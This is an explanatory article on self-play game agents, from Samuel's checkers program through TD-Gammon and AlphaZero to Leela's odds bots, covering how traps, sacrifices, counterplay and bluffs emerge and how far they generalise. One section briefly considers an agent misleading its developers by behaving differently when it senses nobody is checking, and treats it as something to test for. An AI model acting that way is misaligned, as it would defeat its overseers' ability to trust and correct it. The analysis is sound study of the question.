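# Concealed and indirect tactics in self-play game agents, and how far they generalise

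## What is self-play, and what makes a tactic concealed or indirect?

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies or earlier versions of itself. The programmers supply the rules and a score for the final result, and the program improves by playing, often over many thousands of games. Researchers have applied the method to checkers, backgammon, chess, Go, poker and video games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the programs have found strategies that surpass human expertise. Some of those strategies look crafty. Without being programmed to do so, programs give up a piece for an attack that comes much later, meet a threat with a threat elsewhere, or bet on a worthless hand.

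### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning. An agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. In most board games the reward arrives only when the game ends, so an agent that loses after fifty moves has to work out which of them were to blame. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the problem of "temporal credit assignment".

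The agent usually learns a policy and a value estimate. The policy, today nearly always a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value estimate is the outcome the agent expects from a position, learned from the results of earlier games. Lecture slides from Western University, *reinforcement learning 1*, define reward as "what is good" and value as "what is good because it predicts reward". A position can have a high value before either side has won anything in it, so an agent that chooses moves by value will make moves whose benefit comes later.

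In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. It wins about as often as it loses, whereas a novice that played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which of its moves were better. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the agent, and researchers call the resulting sequence of increasingly hard problems an autocurriculum.

### From checkers to AlphaZero

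Self-play is almost as old as computer game-playing. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces on each side. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha had failed a set number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck. Good amateurs who played against the trained program called it ["tricky but beatable"](Samuel).

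Not every tactic in that program was learned. When it was losing, it prolonged the game, because Samuel had slightly reduced the magnitude of each score for every move between the current position and the scored one. The program therefore chose the quickest win or the slowest defeat. A spectator would have seen the delay as stubborn resistance. In his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that the program still could not outplay checker masters. Even so, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work gave the public the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

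TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The network estimated the outcome of each position, chose the moves for both sides by that estimate, and then corrected itself by this rule:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σₖ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

Here Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, w stands for its weights, α is a small step size, and ∇Y(k) measures how each weight affected the estimate at move k. The rule moves each estimate towards the next one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. At the end of the game the real result replaces the next estimate, so over many games information about winning spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

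TD-Gammon's network began with random weights, and its first games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own, but subtler ideas took tens of thousands. With only the raw board as input, it matched Neurogammon, an earlier program of Tesauro's that had learned from expert games. The stronger versions also received features that Tesauro had designed by hand, so they were not purely self-taught. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Human experts had favoured one opening play for 30 years, but gave it up after TD-Gammon's analysis went against it.

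Tesauro thought the dice had helped by forcing the network into varied positions. In a game without chance, he thought, a self-taught program might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He suggested adding randomness, for example by having the program choose its moves according to probabilities.

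AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, did this at scale. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs, a policy and a value. These outputs guided a search through future moves, and the search results were used to train the network. AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

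### Zero-sum games, hidden information and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain the theory behind these programs. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, which makes it a zero-sum game.

Rock-paper-scissors is also a hidden-information game, meaning that the players cannot see everything relevant (papers usually say "imperfect information"). Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that simultaneous moves amount to one player moving first and hiding the move. If the first player writes "rock" on a card and lays it face down, the second player has to guess. If the card were face up, the second player would win every time. In chess and Go, both players can see everything relevant, and such games always have an optimal policy that involves no randomness. With hidden information, optimal play often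 has to be random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each throw a third of the time. A strategy's exploitability is the difference between what equilibrium play guarantees and what the strategy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the opponent's best reply is to always throw paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. That player's exploitability is therefore 0.25, compared with 1 for a player who always throws rock and 0 for the equilibrium player.

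Equilibrium play is defensive and may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player throws each option equally often, so it only breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock. Exploitability is also a crude measure of strength. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, although the first is clearly stronger.

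Self-play need not reach an equilibrium. If each new version learns only the best response to the last one, an agent playing rock-paper-scissors can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without end. Schmid proves that if such a sequence settles down, the strategies form an equilibrium, but he also constructs a game with no hidden information in which it can cycle forever. Later methods therefore use a mixture of past opponents or average over many versions, among other remedies.

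Checking the result is hard too, because in large games nobody can compute the ideal opponent exactly. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training a second agent to beat the first. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this kind of test to Solly, a self-play agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained challengers won about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly with little training and about 0.25 against more advanced versions. These figures are best read as minimums, because a better challenger might find weaknesses these missed.

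### Indirect tactics, traps and bluffs

An indirect tactic is a move that gains nothing immediately but prepares a later gain or limits the opponent's replies. For example, a chess player might put a rook on a closed file because they expect a pawn exchange to open it. In counterplay, the side under pressure makes threats that the opponent must answer instead of continuing to attack. A player whose king is under attack might push a pawn towards promotion, forcing the attacker to use moves to stop it.

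An obscured threat is visible on the board, but the opponent doesn't calculate far enough ahead to see its purpose. A quiet bishop move that prepares checkmate in five is an obscured threat to someone who looks only three moves ahead. It may also be the best move available, in which case the player loses nothing if the opponent sees through it.

A trap is a move that is inferior against the best reply but gains if the opponent errs. Schmid gives a chess example that fits this definition well, though he uses it to explain worst-case reasoning. One move wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. Another wins a rook against almost every reply, but a single reply to it wins the player's queen. A player who assumes a perfect opponent takes the pawn. Going for the rook makes sense only if the player has some reason to think the opponent will miss the right reply.

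A bluff is an action that makes a player's hidden holding look stronger or weaker than it is. For example, a poker player with a very weak hand might raise, hoping the other player will fold. A chess player can set a trap but cannot bluff in this sense, because both players can see all the pieces.

### Three senses of "concealed"

People describe all of these tactics as concealed or deceptive, and the words cover three quite different situations.

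A tactic may be concealed only because the opponent does not calculate far enough ahead to see it. An opponent who calculates further will find it. To test for this kind of concealment, one would give the same position to opponents who look different distances ahead and see which of them respond to the threat.

The rules of the game may also hide the relevant fact. Schmid describes a version of chess in which players cannot see enemy pieces on certain shaded squares. More calculation will not reveal what is there, and a player can at most infer it from the opponent's moves. Researchers could look for bluffing by comparing how the agent acts when its hidden holdings are strong and when they are weak.

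Finally, an agent could hide something from the people who train or oversee it. These people are not players, and they normally see far more than the players do. A poker agent's developers can deal it any hand and read off the probability that it will bet, so its bluffs hide its cards only from the opponent. The agent also would not gain by fooling its developers, as long as the rules of poker alone determine its reward.

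Failing to understand an agent is different from being deceived by it. In the final match of a 1988 backgammon tournament, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made a play that three world-class commentators approved. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon later recommended a different move, which traditional thinking would have rejected. In thousands of simulated continuations, that move scored nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's. The experts had missed its merit, but TD-Gammon was trained only to win at backgammon, and anyone with the program could look up its evaluation of any position.

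Evidence that an agent would mislead its developers would have to show that its behaviour depends on what overseers can see, for instance by changing when there are signs that nobody is checking. A well-timed bluff against an opponent does not show this, and a deep chess combination does not even show that the agent can bluff. Practice in misleading opponents may make an agent more likely to mislead its developers, but that would have to be tested separately.

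### Three claims of generalisation

"Generalises" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the same training method works in a new environment. Samuel expected to have to reprogram his kind of learner for every new application. Silver and colleagues came much closer to a general method by using the same algorithm, network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. But they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each game, so nothing the chess copy learned was used to train the shogi copy.

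A much stronger claim is that an agent trained in one environment performs well in another without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. To test it, they would freeze the network, change the game and measure how well the network plays. AlphaZero's results are not evidence for or against this claim. Its board encoding followed the rules of each game, and shogi uses a larger board and lets players put captured pieces back into play, so the chess network could not have played shogi without changes.

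An intermediate claim is that a trained agent learns a new environment faster than an untrained agent would. If an agent with chess experience becomes good at a new game after a million practice games, that may only show that the training method works there. To measure transfer, the experimenter also needs to give a fresh agent with the same design a million practice games, then calculate the difference in performance between the two agents.

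Any of these claims can be true of an agent's playing strength but false of a particular tactic. For example, an agent's skill might transfer to a new game, and it might win without ever setting a trap, either because its new opponents do not fall for traps or because ordinary good moves are enough.

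## Why do threats and counterplay arise when both players see the whole board?

In chess, Go and noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), both players see the whole board, so neither can bluff. Self-play programs still learn to prepare attacks many moves ahead and to answer one threat with another, although their programmers don't reward either tactic. AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, and training on that result leads it to favour quiet preparatory moves.

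### AlphaZero's training loop

For each position s, AlphaZero's network outputs a policy p and a value v. The value ranges from −1 (a loss for the player whose turn it is) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

These are first impressions, and a search then tests them. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Researchers call each addition a simulation, and during training AlphaZero ran 800 of them before every move. A simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position s along the way, it follows the move a with the highest value of

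Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after move a, from the point of view of the player choosing it. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s) is how many times simulations have visited s, and N(s,a) is how many times they chose a there. Q favours moves that have done well so far, while U favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has seldom tried.

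C(s) sets the balance between the two. *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (ÚFAL, Charles University, 2021) gives it as log((1 + N(s) + 19652) / 19652) + 1.25, which starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. According to the lecture, the AlphaZero papers report no experiments supporting these constants.

Suppose simulations have visited a position 100 times. One move has P = 0.4, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10. Another has P = 0.05, one visit and an average value of 0.05. Their scores are about 0.18 and 0.36, so the next simulation tries the second move. If it turns out badly, its Q falls and the search rarely tries it again, but if it turns out well, the search tries it more often.

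When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and AlphaZero includes the value in the running average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to π. It also adds noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes plays moves that looked unpromising.

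The search usually chooses much better moves than the network does alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it used the search. On that scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.

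*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), a book on AlphaZero's chess written with DeepMind's cooperation, gives an example of this correction from AlphaZero's search for one move against Stockfish. The network initially gave a bishop move a probability of 30% and a central pawn advance 10%. After the search had examined 64 positions, its average expected score was 87% for the pawn advance and 60% for the bishop move, and AlphaZero eventually advanced the pawn.

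The last step is training. For every position in a finished game, the program has stored the search probabilities π and the final result z, again from the point of view of the player to move. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the network's estimate. The second compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's, π. To calculate πᵀ log p, the program multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability in p by its probability in π and adds up the products. In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term discourages very large weights, which helps to stop the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

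If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 but the network gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the second term is about 1.86. Its minimum is about 0.50, reached when the network's probabilities match the search's. The network then immediately gives the better move a high probability in similar positions, and the next search can start from there and look further ahead.

TD-Gammon adjusted its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next, so the effect of a win spread back to earlier positions in steps. AlphaZero trains its estimate for every position directly on the game's final result, including positions long before either player made a threat.

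### A double threat in noughts and crosses

The cells are numbered 1 to 3 along the top row, 4 to 6 along the middle and 7 to 9 along the bottom. X starts in the corner at 1, and O replies at 2. X takes the centre, 5, which threatens to complete the diagonal at 9, so O has to block there. X then plays 7, which threatens to complete both the left column at 4 and the other diagonal at 3. O can block only one of them, and X wins with the other.

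X7 decides the game with a double threat that X5 prepared. X5 took a central cell and forced O to play at 9, where the O does nothing to stop the double threat.

An untrained network's evaluations don't reflect any of this, and its early games are close to random. Suppose X wins 60 of the first 100 games that pass through the position after X5, loses 25 and draws 15. The estimate that minimises the squared error is the average result, which is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35 from X's point of view. The network therefore learns to rate this position as better for X, even though X has not won yet.

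That estimate changes later searches. When a simulation reaches X5, it returns a favourable value without playing the game out. X5 then gets more visits and a higher probability in π, and training raises its probability in p. The same happens to X7. As X plays the follow-up more reliably, it wins more of these games, and the average for the position after X5 rises towards +1. The position after X1 and O2 then looks good for X too, because X has a good continuation from it.

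The network also plays O, so what it learns about X's attack affects its defence. When it searches for a reply to X1, simulations that try O2 now return values close to −1 for O. The search shifts visits to other replies, but most of those lose too. If O takes the opposite corner, 9, X plays 3, O must block at 2, and X7 again makes two threats, at 4 and 5. Only a reply in the centre avoids a loss. As O learns to play there, games that begin with X1 end in draws, and the value of X1, which rose while O was answering badly, falls back towards 0.

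Noughts and crosses is so small that a search of 800 simulations would probably find this double threat without any training. In chess, the gain from a preparatory move may come long after the point where the search stops. In that case, the agent has to rely on what it learned from earlier games to estimate the value of positions it cannot search beyond.

### Why an improving opponent favours moves with several purposes

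A single threat works only until the opponent learns to block it. In self-play this happens quickly, because the defending side also learns from every successful attack. Once the copy playing O blocks reliably, an isolated threat gains nothing, and its value falls back to that of any other move. A double threat keeps its value because one reply cannot block both parts. A block that also makes a threat keeps its value too, because the opponent has to answer it instead of continuing the attack.

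Counterplay of this kind appears in noughts and crosses as soon as O has learned to take the centre. After X1 and O5, suppose X plays the opposite corner, 9. X now plans to take a third corner and make two threats at once. O can try to distract X by playing 3, which threatens to complete a diagonal at 7. But X's block at 7 creates threats at both 4 and 8, so O loses.

If O plays 2 instead, it threatens to complete the middle column at 8. X must block there, and this time the block makes only one threat, at 7. O blocks at 7 and threatens 3, X blocks at 3 and threatens 6, and O blocks at 6 and threatens 4. X then fills 4, the last cell, and the game is drawn. O3 and O2 both force a reply, but the reply to O3 is a winning move for X. All six of O's possible moves make a threat, but against best play the two corners lose and the four edge cells draw. An agent that had learned only to make a threat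 when under pressure, and chose among the six at random, would lose a third of the time, so training favours agents that can tell these threats apart.

Self-play keeps the two players at the same level, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) points out, so the easy wins soon run out. If O were fixed and never learned to block, X could keep winning with single threats and would have little reason to look for anything better.

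This account follows from how the training works, but confirming it directly would require counting multi-purpose moves at different stages of training. The sample games that Silver and colleagues published for AlphaGo Zero are consistent with it. After three hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. The 70-hour game included several battles at once and a complicated ko fight.

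A ko fight in Go consists almost entirely of counterplay. The rules forbid a player from immediately recapturing a stone if that would repeat the position. The player therefore makes a threat elsewhere, the opponent answers it, and the recapture becomes legal. Whoever runs out of threats first loses the fight, so a move that also creates a future threat can help in a later ko.

AlphaGo Zero learned some tactics in a different order from people. Ladders are chases across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it. They are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. One plausible reason is that a ladder can run for dozens of moves and depend on a single stone in the far corner. A person can recognise the repeating pattern and skip to the end, whereas a search that adds one position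 at a time may stop long before that.

In chess, the defending side also caught up. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that the program rediscovered common human openings and then dropped many of them because it had found refutations, just as X1 loses its appeal once O takes the centre. Lai also said that 70–80% of self-play games were draws towards the end of training, and over 90% at tournament speed. Two equal copies could evidently answer most of each other's threats, and answered more of them when they had longer to calculate.

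### What a visible threat can hide

In a zero-sum game where both players see everything, each position has a fixed value under best play. A player can keep that value or lose some of it by a mistake, but no move can increase it. After X1, noughts and crosses is a draw under best play. X's double threat wins only because O played 2, which a perfect opponent would never do. Nobody has worked out the value of chess because the game is too large, though Silver and colleagues note the common belief that it is also a draw.

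A player, then, gains nothing by hoping for a mistake against best play. On an open board, a threat can be hidden only from an opponent whose calculation is limited. For a while, self-play training does reward moves that depend on errors, as X1 showed, but the errors are the agent's own, and the reward shrinks as the agent stops making them. To set traps for a weaker player on purpose, the agent would need an estimate of the mistakes that player would make, which plain self-play doesn't provide.

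How often players can make such errors depends on the game. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) formalises the idea. A player is "at risk" if some available move would give the opponent a k-move winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins against every possible defence. The position after that move is a level-k search trap. O's reply at 2 leads to a level-5 trap, because X can then force a win in five moves, counting both sides. To foresee this, O would have had to examine every line six moves deep, counting its own move and the five that follow.

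A search trap is a property of the position and doesn't have to be set by anyone, unlike an everyday trap, where a player chooses an inferior move and hopes the opponent responds badly. Ramanujan and colleagues add that a search trap is dangerous only if the opponent can find the winning plan. A forced win too deep for either player to calculate has no practical effect on their game.

They looked for shallow traps at set points in 200 games between grandmasters. After 47 moves, again counting both sides, roughly 12% of the positions contained one. In games where a program had chosen a third of the moves at random, the figure was as high as 15%. These figures measure how often a player could have fallen into a trap, and a grandmaster may well have avoided the losing move.

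Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps were very unlikely in Go, although they did not count them there. One careless move can end a chess game because the result depends on a single piece, the king. Go is decided by total territory across the board, which seldom collapses so abruptly. If this is right, a game's rules for winning influence how many sudden, hard-to-see threats an agent meets in training.

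Most chess mistakes do not lose by force, so Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, also defined soft traps. In a soft trap, the opponent's plan only has to improve their position by a set amount Δ, as measured by an evaluation function h. To find these traps, they looked for positions where searches eight and two moves deep disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. They found at least one in 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games. This is a share of games, so it can't be compared directly with the 12%, which is a share of single positions.

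One of their examples shows an obscured threat. Black's king is in check, and the two-move search selects a king move into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can delay for two moves with a bishop check, but still loses a queen and a rook in exchange for White's queen. The deeper search has Black block the check with a pawn instead, which makes White's advance less dangerous. Every piece is visible throughout, and the two searches differ only in how far ahead they look.

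A search can look far ahead and still miss a threat. In their study of search traps, Ramanujan and colleagues also tested UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search that used no trained network and judged positions by random play. On a chess position with a level-5 trap, UCT valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, although the losing move should have scored −1. UCT made this error even though it spent nearly 70% of its time exploring lines deeper than the opponent's winning plan. It averages over many continuations, so one perfect refutation counts for little among dozens of harmless replies until the search concentrates on it.

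AlphaZero also averages position evaluations, but it beat Stockfish, whose search scores each move by the best reply to it. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging helps a neural network because errors in its evaluations tend to cancel out, whereas a best-reply search can carry the largest error to the root of the search tree. AlphaZero's trained policy also directs its search towards strong replies, unlike random play. UCT's failures therefore show why AlphaZero needs a good network, but not how often it misses traps.

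That network can also misjudge positions. Trudeau (2023), in a master's thesis on AlphaZero, points out that search improves play only where the value estimates are accurate, and that their accuracy depends on which positions the network was trained on. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position, which limits its exploration of positions deeper in the game.

### Sacrifice and restriction in AlphaZero's chess

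In chess, AlphaZero is known for giving up material for an advantage that comes much later and for leaving the opponent's pieces with few useful moves. Both are indirect tactics, and the way AlphaZero is trained gives a reason to expect them. Its loss includes the result of the game but no count of pieces, so sacrificing a pawn matters only if it lowers the expected result. The version of Stockfish it played evaluated positions by adding up hand-designed features, including a score for material, so a sacrifice had to be offset by other features or by gains within the moves Stockfish could calculate.

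*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The evidence about style is weaker. The 2018 paper states that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces "for long-term strategic advantage" in "several games". This is the developers' description of selected games, offered as a sign that the program evaluates positions more flexibly than earlier engines. The book by Sadler and Regan is much more detailed, but it is not an independent check, because DeepMind gave them access to unpublished games and the paper thanks Sadler, a grandmaster, for analysing its chess games.

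In a game called "Endgame class", AlphaZero gave up a far-advanced pawn that Sadler had considered one of its strongest assets. While Stockfish's knight went to collect it, AlphaZero pushed its pawns on the other side of the board and shut in the white king. About 25 moves later, the king was still in the corner, a rook could not leave the back row, and nothing could stop another of AlphaZero's pawns from promoting. Sadler interprets the sacrifice as a way to restrict White's pieces, though the game record confirms only the moves.

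"Risky rooks" is easier to verify because the 2017 preprint includes the whole game. Stockfish retreated its queen to the corner. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, and three moves later Stockfish's queen had only two legal moves. It could move to a square where a pawn could take it, or capture a rook that AlphaZero's queen defended. Sadler reports that his own engines also chose the retreat after six hours or more of analysis. That suggests the danger was hard to calculate, though Stockfish was already under pressure and may not have had a better move.

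Lai's explanation is that older engines had long scored mobility, the freedom of pieces to move, but in much the same way everywhere, so they had to give it a low weight. A neural network can give mobility great weight in the positions where it matters and ignore it elsewhere. Sadler and Regan suspect that averaging over many continuations also contributes, since it steers AlphaZero towards positions where most lines are good. Both ideas are plausible, but a few well-chosen games are not enough to decide between them. Counting sacrifices and legal moves across all 1,000 games, and comparing the totals with those from games between other engines, would at least show how distinctive the style is. Only an examination of the network's internal workings could show whether it contains anything like a concept of mobility.

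## When does an agent learn to set traps for weaker opponents?

A trap pays off only if the opponent misses the right reply often enough. As an invented example, suppose an agent can choose between a sound move, which wins 40% of games against anyone, and a trap, which wins 80% if the opponent misses the refutation but only 10% if the opponent finds it. If p is the probability that the opponent misses it, the trap's chance of winning is

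0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

Suppose a trap wins 80% of games when the opponent misses the refutation and 10% when they find it, while an alternative move wins 40%. The trap is the better choice only if the opponent misses the refutation more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. It wins 52% of games against a player who misses the refutation 60% of the time, but only 17% against one who misses it 10% of the time.

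In pure self-play, the opponent usually has a low probability of falling for a trap. It has the same network and search as the agent, and it starts searching one move later, when the trap is already on the board. If the agent's search finds the refutation, its copy's search will probably find it too. If the agent's search misses the refutation, the agent may overrate the move and play it, but it will value the move less as the copy learns to answer it, as with X's corner opening in noughts and crosses. The agent therefore learns to predict how an equal opponent would respond, which can lead it to greatly underestimate how often a trap would work against a weaker one.

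Traps matter most when the agent is already losing. If every move loses against perfect play, one move can be better than another only because of the mistakes the opponent is likely to make. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, discusses a position where Black could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that begins with a sacrifice. He prefers to allow the checkmate because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook is like resigning.

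### Contempt: assuming a weaker opponent

The best-known programs that play from losing positions are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method. They start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, which chess players call "giving odds". Grandmaster Larry Kaufman helps to run them.

The first version relied on a setting called Contempt, described in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, draw and loss. The user enters the difference in Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) between the players, and the program adjusts those probabilities before the search uses them. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares this to telling Leela that its opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for the best winning chances. The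 search then favours sharper positions.

Contempt doesn't change the network's move probabilities, so the Leela Chess Zero project recommends searching at least 10,000 positions per move to get the intended effect. Contempt is also imprecise, because a rating difference indicates that the opponent will make more mistakes but not which ones.

The knight-odds bot went online on Lichess, a free chess site, in November 2023. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), its settings were based on assumed ratings of 2,800 for the human and 3,300 for Leela. Sadler reports that in its early games without the queenside knight, it scored about 92% against opponents with an average rating of 2,389. In March 2024, however, the elite grandmaster David Navara beat it with six wins, two losses and two draws.

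### Training against imitation humans

The developers then changed the network itself. They trained an existing Leela network further on knight-odds games between the Contempt version and an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman) gives a figure of 100,000 to 500,000 training games, depending on the network. Training from scratch would have taken millions. Some of the engines that imitated humans came from Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of human players at particular levels.

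Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, adds in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours in these games. The network therefore learns handicap play for one colour and human play for the other, and the search can look for moves that people are likely to miss. Unlike a copy in self-play, an imitation human also does not learn from its defeats. In the invented example, p would stay at 60% however often the trap worked, and the trap would keep winning more often than the sound move in each new batch of games.

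Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares results before and after the change. The bot scored 30% against Navara before it. In December 2024, with the new network, the bot scored 68% against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. The two matches had only 24 games in total, but other results also suggest that the bot improved. Marcogio9 reports 14 wins, two draws and two losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move.

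Some of this gain may come from familiarity with positions where a piece is missing, rather than from learning to exploit human mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* notes that the ordinary networks coped badly with some handicaps. With bishops missing, they played as if the bishops were still there and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. The new network had practised with a piece missing.

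### How longer searches undo a trap

With an ordinary search, the bot played worse if it searched for too long. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured this in games without the queen against a fixed opponent. The bot won 23% of games when it searched 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. An ordinary search looks for the best moves for both sides, so as it runs longer, the imagined opponent becomes stronger and refutes traps that the real one would fall for.

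Joshi's remedy, search-contempt, limits how much the search can improve the simulated opponent's replies. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a set number of visits. From then on, it chooses replies in the same proportions as it did during those visits, regardless of how well they turn out.

In the invented example, suppose four of the first five visits go to the natural but mistaken reply and one goes to the refutation. The frozen search keeps that ratio and values the trap at 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%, so it chooses the trap over the sound move. An ordinary search would shift its visits to the refutation, and the trap's value would fall towards 10%.

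Joshi found that with this change, the bot won more often when it searched longer, from 37% of games at 100 positions per move to 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000. Against humans online, the Leela bots gained about 150 Elo points. The method only partly solves the problem, since Mcgowan reports that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks.

Joshi also used search-contempt in self-play from the normal starting position, with the freeze set at five visits. Ordinary search had produced mostly draws, with early exchanges of pieces. With search-contempt, decisive results were about as common as draws, and the games contained many trapped pieces and long-term sacrifices. In one level position, ordinary search chose a rook move that kept the balance, but search-contempt chose a pawn advance that led to a position with a true value of about −0.82, close to a certain loss.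 The network initially evaluated that position at 0.004, and five visits were not enough to correct the error. The pawn advance was a trap in the strict sense, and the program set it for a copy of itself because the search underestimated what the copy could calculate.

### Results against grandmasters

McShane (2025) reported in *Man and machine* in May that the knight-odds bot had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in blitz, or fast chess. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, and Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had done even worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games.

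Nakamura later played the rook-odds bot at the same speed and lost 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In a challenge in early 2026, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20–14 (Leela Chess Zero, 2026, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*).

The bots do worse when people have more time. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played the knight-odds bot in January 2025 with an hour per player plus 30 seconds per move. Kaufman (2025) reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. He also reports there that Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's top players, lost 8.5–0.5 in blitz.

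Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games at rook odds, of which the bot won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its performance rating was 2,321, compared with 2,909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters. This gap is weak evidence that extra time especially helps people against traps by letting them find more refutations. Human play usually differs by about 500 points between these speeds, which leaves only about 100 points to explain, and the two groups of opponents were very different.

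### What the bots do on the board

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess article, shows the bot Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although the retreat worsens Leela's position and a player of equal strength would probably punish it. The bot also chooses unusual pawn structures that human opponents have little experience with.

Avoiding exchanges can be sound play rather than a trap. Kaufman points out that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Avoiding an exchange suggests that the bot is relying on mistakes only when it plays a weaker move to do so, as in the knight retreat.

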